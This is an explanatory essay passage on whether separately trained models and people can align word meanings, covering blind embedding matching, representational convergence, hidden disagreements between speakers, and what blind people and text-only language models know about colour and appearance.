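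With only 10 concepts, the correlation between the score and how many pairs were right was just 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Each new concept adds relations to all the others, which makes accidental resemblances between patterns less likely. Swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as two fruits, was harder to detect because it lowered the score by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts of different kinds. Apples and pears have such similar relations to other concepts that a little noise can hide a swap between them.

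Roads and Love did not search for the best pairing, so their study has no success rate. They also point out that a search could not find the right pairing if there were only two concepts, or if all the concepts were equally similar to each other, because every pairing would score the same. Their main analysis also used human help, because people and software had already labelled the objects in the images. An additional test that started from pixels also gave fairly good agreement.

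Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) later carried out the search itself in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, combining more than 30 image models with 27 language models. For each category, such as "cat" or "ship", they averaged the embeddings of many pictures and, separately, those of several phrases. They then looked for the pairing of picture averages with phrase averages that best preserved the distances between categories, much as in the colour study. With ten categories, there are few enough pairings for a computer to find the best one with certainty. For the most successful image model, which had learned from pictures without captions, the best pairing was up to 80% correct on one set of ten categories and up to 100% on another. A random pairing gets 10% right on average.

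Those figures depend on someone having already sorted the pictures into categories. When the researchers instead let a program group the pictures by similarity, and then matched the groups with words, at most 51.1% of the pictures received the right label. Accuracy also fell as the number of categories grew, even though the researchers had used the correct pairing to pick subsets of 100 categories in which the two kinds of embedding already agreed well. It was high mainly for sets of fewer than 40.

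Roads and Love found instead that more concepts help, but they measured whether better pairings tend to get better scores. Schnaus and colleagues had to find the best pairing, and the number of possible pairings grows enormously with each added category. Larger sets also contain finer distinctions, which pictures and text may represent differently. Schnaus and colleagues also mention that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, hardly appear in pictures, and that symmetries can leave several pairings equally good.

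People's own descriptions may not do much better on fine distinctions. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared how alike materials looked to people with how alike people's descriptions of them were. It reports that the two patterns matched by broad category but not sample by sample.

### Translating between two text models

Matching works best so far between systems that have both learned from text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, a program that translates one model's embeddings into another's. This is harder than matching two fixed lists, because the program trains on one model's embeddings of a million texts and the other model's embeddings of a million different texts, so it never sees two embeddings of the same text.

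A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and vec2vec is trained to produce translations that it misclassifies. Vec2vec is also trained to return an embedding to where it started when it is translated into the other model's format and back, and to keep texts close together if they were close before. The researchers tested it on new texts by checking whether each translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Across 20 combinations of five text models, 82% to 100% of translations passed this test. Some of those models descend from the same network, and their embeddings were so alike that they hardly needed translating. For the rest, untranslated embeddings almost never passed, but vec2vec's translations usually did.

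The success rate depends a good deal on the conditions. In one test, it was 92% with a million texts from the first model and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000. A program trained mostly on Wikipedia text did well on tweets, but its success rate on medical records fell to 1% for some pairs of models. The success rate between the text models and CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, ranged from almost zero to 72%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

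This is impressive agreement for two text-only systems with enough ordinary text. It concerns whole passages rather than single words, but it shows that the pattern of similarities can be distinctive enough to make examples unnecessary. Neither system learns from it what a swan looks like. Only the experiments with pictures connect words to something outside text, and those have succeeded with tens of categories, not a whole vocabulary.

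### Do separately trained models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed a bolder idea that might explain these successes, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as networks grow, they are converging on the same statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. If so, matching should get easier with each generation of models.

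Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the evidence came from the way researchers had measured similarity. Longer embeddings tend to look more alike by chance on some common measures. Researchers also usually report the most similar pair of layers, so networks with more layers tend to score higher because there are more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

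After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures that compare entire arrangements of items, but the overlap between items' nearest neighbours remained. If a picture of a goose is among the nearest neighbours of a picture of a swan, the goose's caption tends to be among the nearest neighbours of the swan's caption. The distances between neighbours did not match across models.

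In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think this understates the agreement. For each model, they joined all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total link length, then compared which items were directly linked. These links connect the whole collection, not just small neighbourhoods, and larger models agreed more on them too, even after the same correction. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to agree. Models therefore seem to be converging on which things are near each other, and much less on how far apart they are.

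*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the reported alignment may partly reflect chance correlations, which become more common as models grow. This is a fair criticism of the uncorrected scores, but the agreement about neighbours remained in a test designed to remove chance similarity.

Convergence of this kind doesn't guarantee that anyone could match two systems without examples, because the researchers who measure it already know which caption belongs to which picture. The judgments of colour-blind people and people with typical colour vision also resembled each other when each colour was paired with itself, yet the search failed when it wasn't given the pairings. Schnaus and colleagues relied on distances, on which models agree least, and this may be one reason their method struggled with larger sets.

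### Dragons

Even a perfect match between two systems would not show whether the words in them refer to anything. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, think the evidence for shared structure is strong, but they deny that it reveals the fundamental structure of reality. Their example is "dragon". In English text, the word's embedding is close to those of "serpent" and "monster", and the same is true of its Portuguese translation in Portuguese text. Pictures of dragons also resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Although dragons don't exist, the three patterns match as well for dragons as they do for many real animals.

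So agreement across languages and pictures doesn't prove contact with the world, just as the two chemists' agreement about phlogiston didn't. But the example doesn't show that "swan" fails to refer, or that a text-only system would confuse swans with dragons. Many texts describe dragons as mythical, and hardly any describe swans that way, so the two words relate differently to "myth" and "zoo". A system could use this difference to sort real animals from imaginary ones. Text from 1750 would not have given it a similar clue about "phlogiston", because the people who wrote about phlogiston then believed in it.

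Ramidi and Scharp think that patterns in text can connect words to the world. When things occur together in people's experience, people use the words for them together, so the pattern in the text has a cause outside the text. They apply this to Bender and Koller's octopus. With a camera, it could build its own embedding of what it saw and search for a way to match that embedding to the islanders' words. It might then work out what a coconut looks like without having seen one.

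The blind-matching experiments make this conceivable, although the octopus would have to match far more than ten categories. But its camera would then fill the role Harnad gives the senses. The camera would provide the octopus's contact with the world, and matching would only extend that contact to the islanders' words. If two text-only octopuses matched their embeddings perfectly, each could translate the other's words, but any contact those words had with coconuts would still have to come from the people who wrote the messages.

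## Can speakers tell from conversation alone that they agree?

Ann and Ben used "swan" differently for years and found out only because she wrote to him about a pouch. Two speakers who never come across such a case may go on thinking they agree. How safe that assumption is depends on how often people who share a word use it differently, and on whether their conversations would reveal the difference.

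### How many meanings "finch" has

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare animals or politicians. Each participant got one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others, such as a whale or a penguin, was more similar to it. There were 36 pairs, and each came up twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing.

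The researchers then used a statistical model to group people who had answered alike. The model used more groups only when they explained the answers much better. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Depending on the animal, two people chosen at random had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group.

To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula from ecology. If a survey finds *f₁* species exactly once and *f₂* species exactly twice, it has probably missed about *f₁*²/(2*f₂*) others. For example, a survey that finds four species once and two species twice has probably missed about four. Using a refined version of this formula, they concluded that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants of meaning.

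In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Their answers formed 6 to 11 groups for each animal. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful.

Participants in the first experiment also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They typically said about two thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. Their guesses rose only for answers that at least 80% of people shared. Most people therefore assume that others mean the same thing by "finch" as they do, and have little reason to ask.

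None of this shows that people use "seal" for different animals. Someone who finds seals graceful and someone who doesn't can pick out the same seals at a zoo, and nobody in the study had to decide which animals were seals. Marti and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have differed over the meaning of "graceful" rather than over seals. Piantadosi, who also worked on the study, could reply that a different pattern of associations is a different meaning. But semantic alignment requires only that two speakers' words have the same referents.

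The linguist William Labov came closer to measuring which things people apply a word to in 1973, when he asked people to name vessels that varied in width, depth, contents and whether they had a handle. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) reports that people differed widely in what they called a cup, a mug, a bowl or a vase. They disagreed more about unusual vessels than about typical ones, so two people could share a kitchen for a long time before a misunderstanding showed that they used these words differently.

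People can also differ over clear cases, though perhaps only in degree. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated the emotions in 1,028 of the faces. The raters disagreed most about whether a face was positive or negative when it was designed to be ambiguous. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. All of them might still have called those faces happy, so this too may be a difference in meaning but not in extension.

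### Two parked vans

Conversation gives speakers frequent chances to discover that they mean different things. People ask for or offer a correction about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research cited by Abbaschian (2026) in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. But someone has to notice that something is wrong before it can be corrected. People are also less likely to start a correction when they know their partner is artificial.

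Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, looked for misunderstandings that the speakers had missed, at least at first. They used 128 recorded conversations in which one person described a route on a map to a partner who had a slightly different map. Neither could see the other's map. In one example, the first person's map shows two parked vans and the partner's shows only one of them. The first person says to go to the parked van, meaning the one missing from the partner's map. The partner accepts the instruction and heads for the wrong van.

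For each of about 13,000 references to landmarks, the researchers had GPT-5 work out which landmark the speaker meant and which one the hearer thought the speaker meant. They treated two names for the same landmark, such as "cliffs" and "sandstone cliffs", as equivalent.

| Landmark | References | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| The same on both maps | 8,333 | 0.2% |
| Under a different name on each map | 914 | 1.4% |
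| On only one map | 2,878 | 3.2% |
| Twice on one map, once on the other | 956 | 12.0% |
| All | 13,081 | 1.8% |

GPT-5's labelling errors make the overall figure less certain. A person checked three conversations and found that GPT-5 had made at least one error in labelling 5.6% of the references, a larger share than it had counted as misunderstood. It also missed a case where the person giving directions mistook the end of the route for the start, so the partners misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. Li and colleagues think seeing both maps made it harder for the model to recognise what each person didn't know. Still, the difference between 0.2% and 12.0% is too large for a few labelling errors to explain.

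These partners agreed about what "parked van" means and differed only over which van one of them was talking about. Their conversations show that a hearer can say "okay" sincerely and still be mistaken. In Noble and colleagues' model of word meaning negotiation, acceptance puts a relation into the common ground, but a hearer thinking of the wrong van will accept an instruction as readily as one thinking of the right van.

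Two speakers who always succeed in what they do together may still mean different things by their words. A mistake about a van usually comes to light when the next instruction makes no sense on the partner's map, but a difference in meaning doesn't always come to light this way.

### Full marks for opposite meanings

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, built a game for simple learning programs, or *agents*. One agent sees a light that is either red or green and sends a signal. Another agent, in a separate environment, receives the signal and either opens or closes a switch. The right action depends on the light, for example:

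| | Open the switch | Close the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1 | −1 |
| Green light | −1 | 1 |

Both agents get the reward in the table, which neither of them knows. The sender never sees what the receiver does, and the receiver never sees the light. They take turns as sender and receiver, invent their own signals and become more likely to repeat whatever has earned a reward.

Suppose Ann and Ben play this game and end up with two signals, "ka" and "lo". They can succeed every time in either of two ways.

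| | Same meanings | Opposite meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sees red | She sends "ka" and Ben opens | She sends "ka" and Ben opens |
| Ann sees green | She sends "lo" and Ben closes | She sends "lo" and Ben closes |
| Ben sees red | He sends "ka" and Ann opens | He sends "lo" and Ann opens |
| Ben sees green | He sends "lo" and Ann closes | He sends "ka" and Ann closes |

In the right-hand column, Ann uses "ka" for red and Ben uses it for green. Each has learned to respond correctly to the other's signals, so nothing goes wrong and neither has a reason to change. The swap changes nothing they can observe.

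They could even draw the same false conclusion from their success. Ann sends "ka" when she sees red and closes the switch when she hears "ka". If she assumes that Ben uses "ka" as she does, she will infer that the switch should be closed when the light is red. Ben sends "lo" when he sees red and closes the switch when he hears "lo", so if he makes the same assumption about "lo", he will infer the same thing. Both are wrong, and comparing their conclusions would only make them more confident.

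Kondylidis and colleagues ran each version of the game 1,000 times. They gave the agents 10,000 rounds to settle on their signals, then changed who could play with whom for another 10,000. They measured how similarly the agents used signals on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents at the start | Reward | Alignment | Change | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 0.48 | A third joins | 0.80 |
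| Three, all playing with each other | 0.99 | 0.98 | A fourth joins | 0.99 |
| Three, two of whom never play together | 0.99 | 0.68 | All play together | 0.71 |

The 0.48 is an average of runs that mostly fell near one of two extremes. In about 40% of the runs, the receiver nearly always did what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal, and in another 40% it almost never did. Both kinds of pair earned full reward, and the difference showed only when a third agent arrived.

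The opposite meanings no longer work once a third player, Cleo, joins. She can respond to "ka" in only one way, so if Ann sends it for red and Ben sends it for green, Cleo will do the wrong thing for one of them. The same argument applies to Ann and Ben when they are listening, so three players who all play with each other can succeed every time only if they share their meanings.

Adding agents is not enough if some never play together. If Ann plays with both Ben and Cleo, but Ben and Cleo never play with each other, those two can share one use while Ann has the opposite one. If that happens in half of the runs, the average alignment over the three pairs is (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or about 0.67, close to the 0.68 in the experiment. Four agents split into two groups, each playing only with the other group, had the same problem.

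Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a population needs at least three agents and that all of them must interact with one another. The second condition seems stronger than necessary. Suppose five agents sit in a ring and play only with their neighbours. Because the number of agents is odd, following the signals round the ring links each agent's way of sending to everyone else's, so in principle they can all succeed only by sharing their meanings. Learning agents might still fail to reach shared meanings in practice.

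Real speakers usually have more information than these agents. If Ann knew that a red light required her to open the switch, she would notice that she did the opposite when she heard her own signal for red. People talking about swans know many of the implications of what they say, and they can ask each other questions. But the experiment does show that success in a joint task does not guarantee shared meanings. If Ann and Ben have only written to each other, writing to a third birdwatcher would be a better check than exchanging more letters of the same kind.

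### Learning Italian by ordering drinks

Two speakers who start with no words in common can still notice mistakes if they know how a task goes. In *I-SSA*, Atencia and Schorlemmer argue that whether two agents' words match often depends on the interaction they are in, so the state of that interaction should help them work out a match. In a later example of theirs, a customer who speaks only English orders drinks from a waiter who speaks only Italian. Both know the steps of placing an order, and over many orders they learn which translations let them complete one.

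*Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2017) replaces the fixed steps with rules about what may be said when. For example, the customer may name a drink only after the waiter asks for a drink order, and may not order both beer and wine. The waiter gives each possible translation of a foreign word a weight. Whenever he hears the word, he raises the weight of each translation that would be allowed at that point by 30% and lowers the weight of the others by 30%, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

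Suppose a listener knows seven words and hears "beer" for the first time, at a point where the rules allow only three of them as translations. Each of the seven starts with a weight of 1/7, or about 14%. The three allowed translations rise to 19% and the other four fall to 10%. To work out which drink "beer" means, he needs a rule that treats the drinks differently, such as the one that requires him to ask about size after an order for beer but not wine.

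A translation may also break a rule because of an earlier mistake. If the waiter took "water" for wine, he will think the customer can't now be ordering beer. Chocron and Schorlemmer therefore tested a second method, which divides the blame between the two translations depending on how sure the waiter was of each. With ten words and twelve rules per task, agents using the second method scored 0.8 out of 1 for correct translations after 33 conversations, compared with 47 for the simpler method. With only six rules, the second method took 139 conversations to reach that score, and the simpler one hadn't reached it after 200.

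In the rules for ordering drinks, "pint" and "half pint" have the same role, since the customer may say either one after the waiter asks about size. However many drinks the customer orders, the waiter can't work out from the order of the messages which word means the larger glass. He could keep bringing the wrong size without either speaker breaking a rule. The customer would see the mistake in the glass, but agents who have only the messages would need another task in which the two words have different roles. Chocron and Schorlemmer's experiments included such tasks. They also assumed that both agents had the same rules for every task, so the agents needed to share a lot before they started talking.

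### Taking the word away

Two people who already share most of a language can ask each other what they mean by a word they suspect they use differently. Locke described a meeting of physicians who were arguing over whether any "liquor", then a general word for a liquid, passes through the fibres of the nerves. He asked them to settle first what they meant by the word, and they found that each of them meant something different. They differed very little over whether some fine fluid flowed through the nerves, and decided that whether to call it liquor wasn't worth arguing about. Clearing up the word showed the physicians how nearly they agreed, but it didn't bring them closer to the truth, since nerves signal electrically and not by a flow of fluid.

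In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers turns Locke's request into a procedure that requires no definitions. The speakers stop using the disputed word and look for a part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the facts, and if they can't, it was probably only about the word.

In the black-swan case, Ann and Ben would stop using the word "swan". They might then agree that the Australian birds are black, have long necks and are close relatives of the birds on the park pond. In that case, they would disagree only about the name. If Ann instead denied that the birds were related, their dispute would be factual, and an ornithologist could settle it.

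Chalmers also suggests replacing the banned word with two new ones. Ann and Ben could use "swan₁" for the white species only and "swan₂" for the whole genus, then ask whether they disagree about either. They would probably agree that Australia has no native swans₁ but does have native swans₂. Chalmers thinks that in most such cases it no longer matters which of the two the old word *really* meant. He makes an exception for cases where something depends on the word itself, such as a law that protects "swans".

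The test shows that two speakers have different beliefs about a word, but the word may still refer to the same thing for both. Chalmers discusses William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they all defer to their community about what "go round" means, as Chalmers says they might, then they mean the same thing by it and one side is wrong. He still calls the dispute verbal because it comes from a disagreement about the phrase. On an externalist view, Ann and Ben could likewise discover a verbal dispute over "swan" even though their words had always referred to the same birds.

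Speakers may also differ over the words that remain after a ban. If Ann uses "neck" for the whole front of a bird, she and Ben will seem to disagree about how long a goose's neck is once they ban "swan". They can ban "neck" next and continue, but each ban leaves them fewer words. Chalmers calls running out of words *vocabulary exhaustion*. Two people whose language had only one moral word, "good", could not state a moral disagreement without it, even if the disagreement were real. He thinks this happens in English only with words for especially basic concepts. It happens much sooner in a small vocabulary. If Ann and Ben had only the ten-word dictionary, and Ann counted bats as birds and their fur as feathers, banning "bird" would leave them agreeing about feathers. Banning "feather" as well would leave them no way to describe the difference.

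A more common difficulty is that the test starts from a dispute, but hidden differences often look like agreement. Chalmers mentions such *verbal agreement* only briefly. Suppose Ann and Ben both say that a certain lake has swans, but she has seen only pelicans there and he has seen only mute swans. They could ban the word "swan" here too and describe the birds they saw. But people can't do this for every sentence they agree on, and the participants in Marti and colleagues' study would have seen little need to.

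They could instead check a sample of cases. If Ann and Ben differ over 2% of the birds that come up, and the birds come up at random, they have a 36% chance of getting through 50 birds without finding a difference and a 5% chance of getting through 150. In practice the birds don't come up at random. Ann and Ben would learn no more from a thousand conversations about the park pond than from one, because the pond has only mute swans on it. They will learn more from a few questions about unusual birds, real or imaginary, like the questions Carnap wanted to ask about horses and unicorns. Even with such questions, early speakers on Earth and Twin Earth could not have found out that their "water" referred to different liquids.

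### Getting along without the same concept

Ann and Ben may not need to know that they agree. The psychologist Gregory Murphy argued that people who grow up in the same community come to share concepts because mistakes get them into trouble. A child who calls sheep "dogs" will soon find that others don't understand. Kabbach and Herbelot doubt that communication requires this much sharing. They distinguish agreement from compatibility and suggest that speakers cooperate mainly to avoid conflict, not to agree as much as possible.

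Their evidence comes from models that represent each word by the words that occur near it. They trained the models on different collections of text to stand for speakers with different experience. They then simulated an attempt to coordinate by selecting the parts of each model that best matched people's ratings of how similar certain pairs of words were. The models nearly always matched the ratings better, but their representations of the whole vocabulary did not reliably become more alike. Two speakers might likewise come to give the same answers about the words they discuss while differing as much as before in what they mean by other words. The models did not communicate with each other, though, so the experiment shows that this is possible, not that people do it.

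Murphy's account also helps explain why hidden differences survive. Conversation is likely to remove differences that interfere with what people are doing, such as calling a sheep a dog, which causes trouble almost at once. It is likely to leave many harmless differences in place, such as whether speakers think seals are graceful.

Neither semantic alignment nor compatibility requires identical concepts, but compatibility is the weaker condition. It allows Ann and Ben to use "swan" for different birds as long as the birds they would classify differently never come up. That was enough at the park pond, but it would not be enough if they each counted the swans on half of a large lake and added their totals. The sum would include Ann's pelicans, and neither of them would notice the error.

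## What people and models learn about things they know only through words

Ann and Ben have both seen swans, so neither had to learn what "white" means from the other's letters. John Locke thought nobody could learn it from words alone. *Aligning sensations*, an essay from 2026, quotes his story of a studious blind man who read books and asked his friends about colours until he boasted that he understood "scarlet". When a friend asked what it was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

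Since Locke's time, researchers have tested what people blind from birth know about colour and appearance, and have asked similar questions of language models trained on text. Both learn far more from words than Locke expected, but nearly all the tests measure only one of two abilities that make up knowing a word.

### Relating words and applying them

The philosopher Diego Marconi described the two abilities in *Lexical Competence* (1997). *Inferential competence* is the ability to relate words to other words. Someone who has it for "swan" can define the word and infer from "there's a swan on the pond" that there is a bird on the water. *Referential competence* is the ability to apply words to things, for example by picking out the swan among the ducks. Putnam, who could not tell an elm from a beech, had some inferential competence with those words but very little referential competence.

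People can know how colour words relate to each other without being able to apply them to objects. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a person blind from birth choosing a shirt to match their trousers. They may know that red is closer to orange than to green, but they can't tell by themselves which shirt is red. According to *The Enigma of Number*, young sighted children say "yellow banana" at an early age but can't pick out unfamiliar objects by colour, so having seen yellow things is not enough to apply the word. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* explains that people with this condition share the colour vocabulary of those around them but confuse certain colours, such as red and brown.

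### Sorting animals by name

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. The participants worked only with animals' names, in Braille or in print. In one task they ranked 13 animals by size. The two groups' average rankings were nearly identical, and 15 of the blind participants and 19 of the sighted ones ranked elephants above rhinos. But individual blind participants were less consistent. Their rankings agreed 50% on average with the ranking given by a separate sighted group, compared with 81% for the sighted participants.

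In another task, participants sorted 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile. They then correlated the results. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Ease of description |
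|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The last column shows how easily sighted people could put each feature into words. It is roughly the chance that two of them would use the same word to describe the pile an animal was in. For example, if six out of ten people said "white" and four said "cream", the figure would be (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 0.47.

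Blind participants did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest feature to describe. Sighted participants put swans in a white pile with polar bears and sheep, but the blind participants' piles showed no such group. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have done best on colour.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, most blind participants chose the giraffe, which is not a bird, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Similarly, 55% of the blind participants said that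 sharks have scales, because sharks are fish, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

Inferring an animal's colour from its kind works badly because related animals often differ in colour and unrelated ones often share it. But there are other explanations for the result. Locke thought a blind person who had felt other shapes could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour. Kim and colleagues say their data don't fully exclude this. Another possibility is that people seldom mention the colours of animals. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to the study in a letter based on an analysis of subtitles. Its title states that sighted people's language "is not helpful" for learning typical animal colours.

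Relying on kind helps with a word like "swan". Ann decided from looking at swans that they were white by definition. A person who thinks of a swan as a kind of bird and has never seen a white one has less reason to deny that the black birds in Australia are swans, and might agree with Ben about which species are swans sooner than Ann did.

### Why two bananas have the same colour

A person can know that bananas are yellow without knowing why they all have much the same colour, and vice versa. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues tested both kinds of knowledge in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), again with about 20 people in each group.

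When asked for the common colours of 54 things, blind participants agreed on the answers much less than sighted participants did. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that only half of the blind participants in this line of research called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all of the sighted ones did.

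To test deeper knowledge, the researchers asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely two things of the same type were to have the same colour. Both groups thought this likely for two lemons, which get their colour from nature, and unlikely for two cars, which makers can paint any colour. They also thought it likely for two stop signs, because drivers rely on the colour to recognise them. The researchers also asked how likely two people were to use a thing for the same purpose. Here participants gave high ratings to artefacts and low ones to natural things, so they weren't simply calling natural things more uniform in every way.

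Blind participants expected somewhat less uniformity of colour in familiar natural things than sighted participants did. This difference disappeared for invented objects, which neither group could have seen or read about. Blind participants also gave coherent explanations of how things get their colours. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people "conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts".

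This is good evidence against the view that blind people can only repeat phrases about colour, because someone who had only memorised "stop signs are red" could not work out how uniform in colour an unfamiliar object would be. But both this result and the sorting tasks concern inferential competence. The participants related names to colours, uses and other names, and were not asked to find a yellow thing. The findings don't challenge Locke's claim that blind people lack the experience of scarlet, although his trumpet example gives a poor idea of how much they understand.

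People can also know a fact about colour without using it. In an earlier study described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting the same foods into groups.

### What touch and hearing contribute

The blind participants could have learned some of what they knew by touch. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that people who can't see can learn sizes and shapes this way. They may have felt fur when stroking a dog, or learned an elephant's shape from a toy. Touch could explain some of the agreement about shape, but it is unlikely to explain how they knew that elephants are bigger than rhinos.

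Blind people can also apply many words to things using their other senses. A blind birdwatcher can recognise a whooper swan by the call that gave the bird its name. But this kind of ability doesn't pass automatically from one sense to another. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who gained sight through treatment. They could tell objects apart by looking but could not connect what they saw with the objects they knew by touch.

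Colour is a better test of what language contributes, because nobody can feel or hear it. But blind people can still draw on other experience when they think about colour, such as tasting ripe fruit or searching for something in a hurry. In a study by Hauptman and colleagues, 19 people blind from birth guessed how many colours various artefacts would have. They gave fairy-tale books more colours than instruction manuals, and one participant explained that colours catch a child's attention. That answer draws on knowledge of children, which people get from living among them as well as from reading.

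A language model trained only on text has no such experience, so the same researchers asked a text-only version of GPT-4 the same questions. Each blind participant's guesses about 60 artefacts correlated on average at 0.59 with a sighted group's and at 0.50 with the model's. Two groups of sighted people agreed more closely, at 0.72. The artefacts came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as the storybook and the manual. The model agreed with blind participants (0.60) but not reliably with sighted ones (0.23) about how much the two members of a pair differed. One would expect this if the blind participants and the model both relied on information from language, but with only 30 pairs, the gap between the two correlations may be partly chance.

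When the researchers asked why it had assigned few colours to a manual, the model wrote, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", though it had never seen one. Sighted people write such sentences, and a model can learn to produce them in the right context. Its answer about manuals may still be correct, but the sentence isn't evidence of how it reached that answer.

### Colour and direction in text

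Earlier studies had found that text contains a good deal of information about colour. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared how text-trained models represent colour terms with how people perceive the colours, and found that the two structures partly matched. The researchers did not expect a complete match, because people use colour words for more than describing what they see.

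In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few examples of words such as "left" alongside small grids typed out as text, and of colour names alongside numerical colour codes. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often extend the pattern to words missing from the examples, such as "right". This is one of the few studies that test referential competence, since the model has to apply a word to something it has received. Here those things are positions in text and strings of numbers, which a text-only system can take in directly.

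A model can also go wrong by following what people say too closely. People have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow and more reason to mention that one is green. Hauptman and colleagues, citing *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), report that some smaller models therefore call bananas green, a mistake blind people don't make. Liu and colleagues were studying associations such as red with hot and blue with cold, which many people blind from birth share. Larger models mostly avoid mistakes like the green banana. GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, so the colours of animals are in the text somewhere, but a person would have to read an enormous amount to come across them all.

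### Ratings of 4,442 words

The most thorough comparison of people and models so far is Xu, Peng and colleagues' (2025) *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which covers many features besides colour. It uses two existing collections of ratings by people. In one, 829 people rated words on seven features that don't refer to a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each of six senses, including touch and the sense of the body's internal state, and through movements of five parts of the body. The two collections share 4,442 words.

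The researchers gave the models the same instructions as the people, except for one phrase. When they asked how much "you" experience something by smelling it, the model replied that it had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

People don't fully agree on these ratings, so the researchers compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of features on which they found no clear sign that the model did worse.

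| Features | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models did not match people on any of the eleven sensory and movement features. The researchers also treated each word's ratings as a point in space to see how the features fit together. "Pasta" should be nearer to "noodles" than to "roses", even though pasta and roses both smell. They then checked whether words close together for people were also close together for the models. For the two OpenAI models, the match was only slightly worse for the senses than for the other features, but much worse for movement. For Google's models, it was much worse for both.

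Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom put movements into words, or that movement is harder to learn about without a body. They also think that learning from images helps. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in its gains. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26%.

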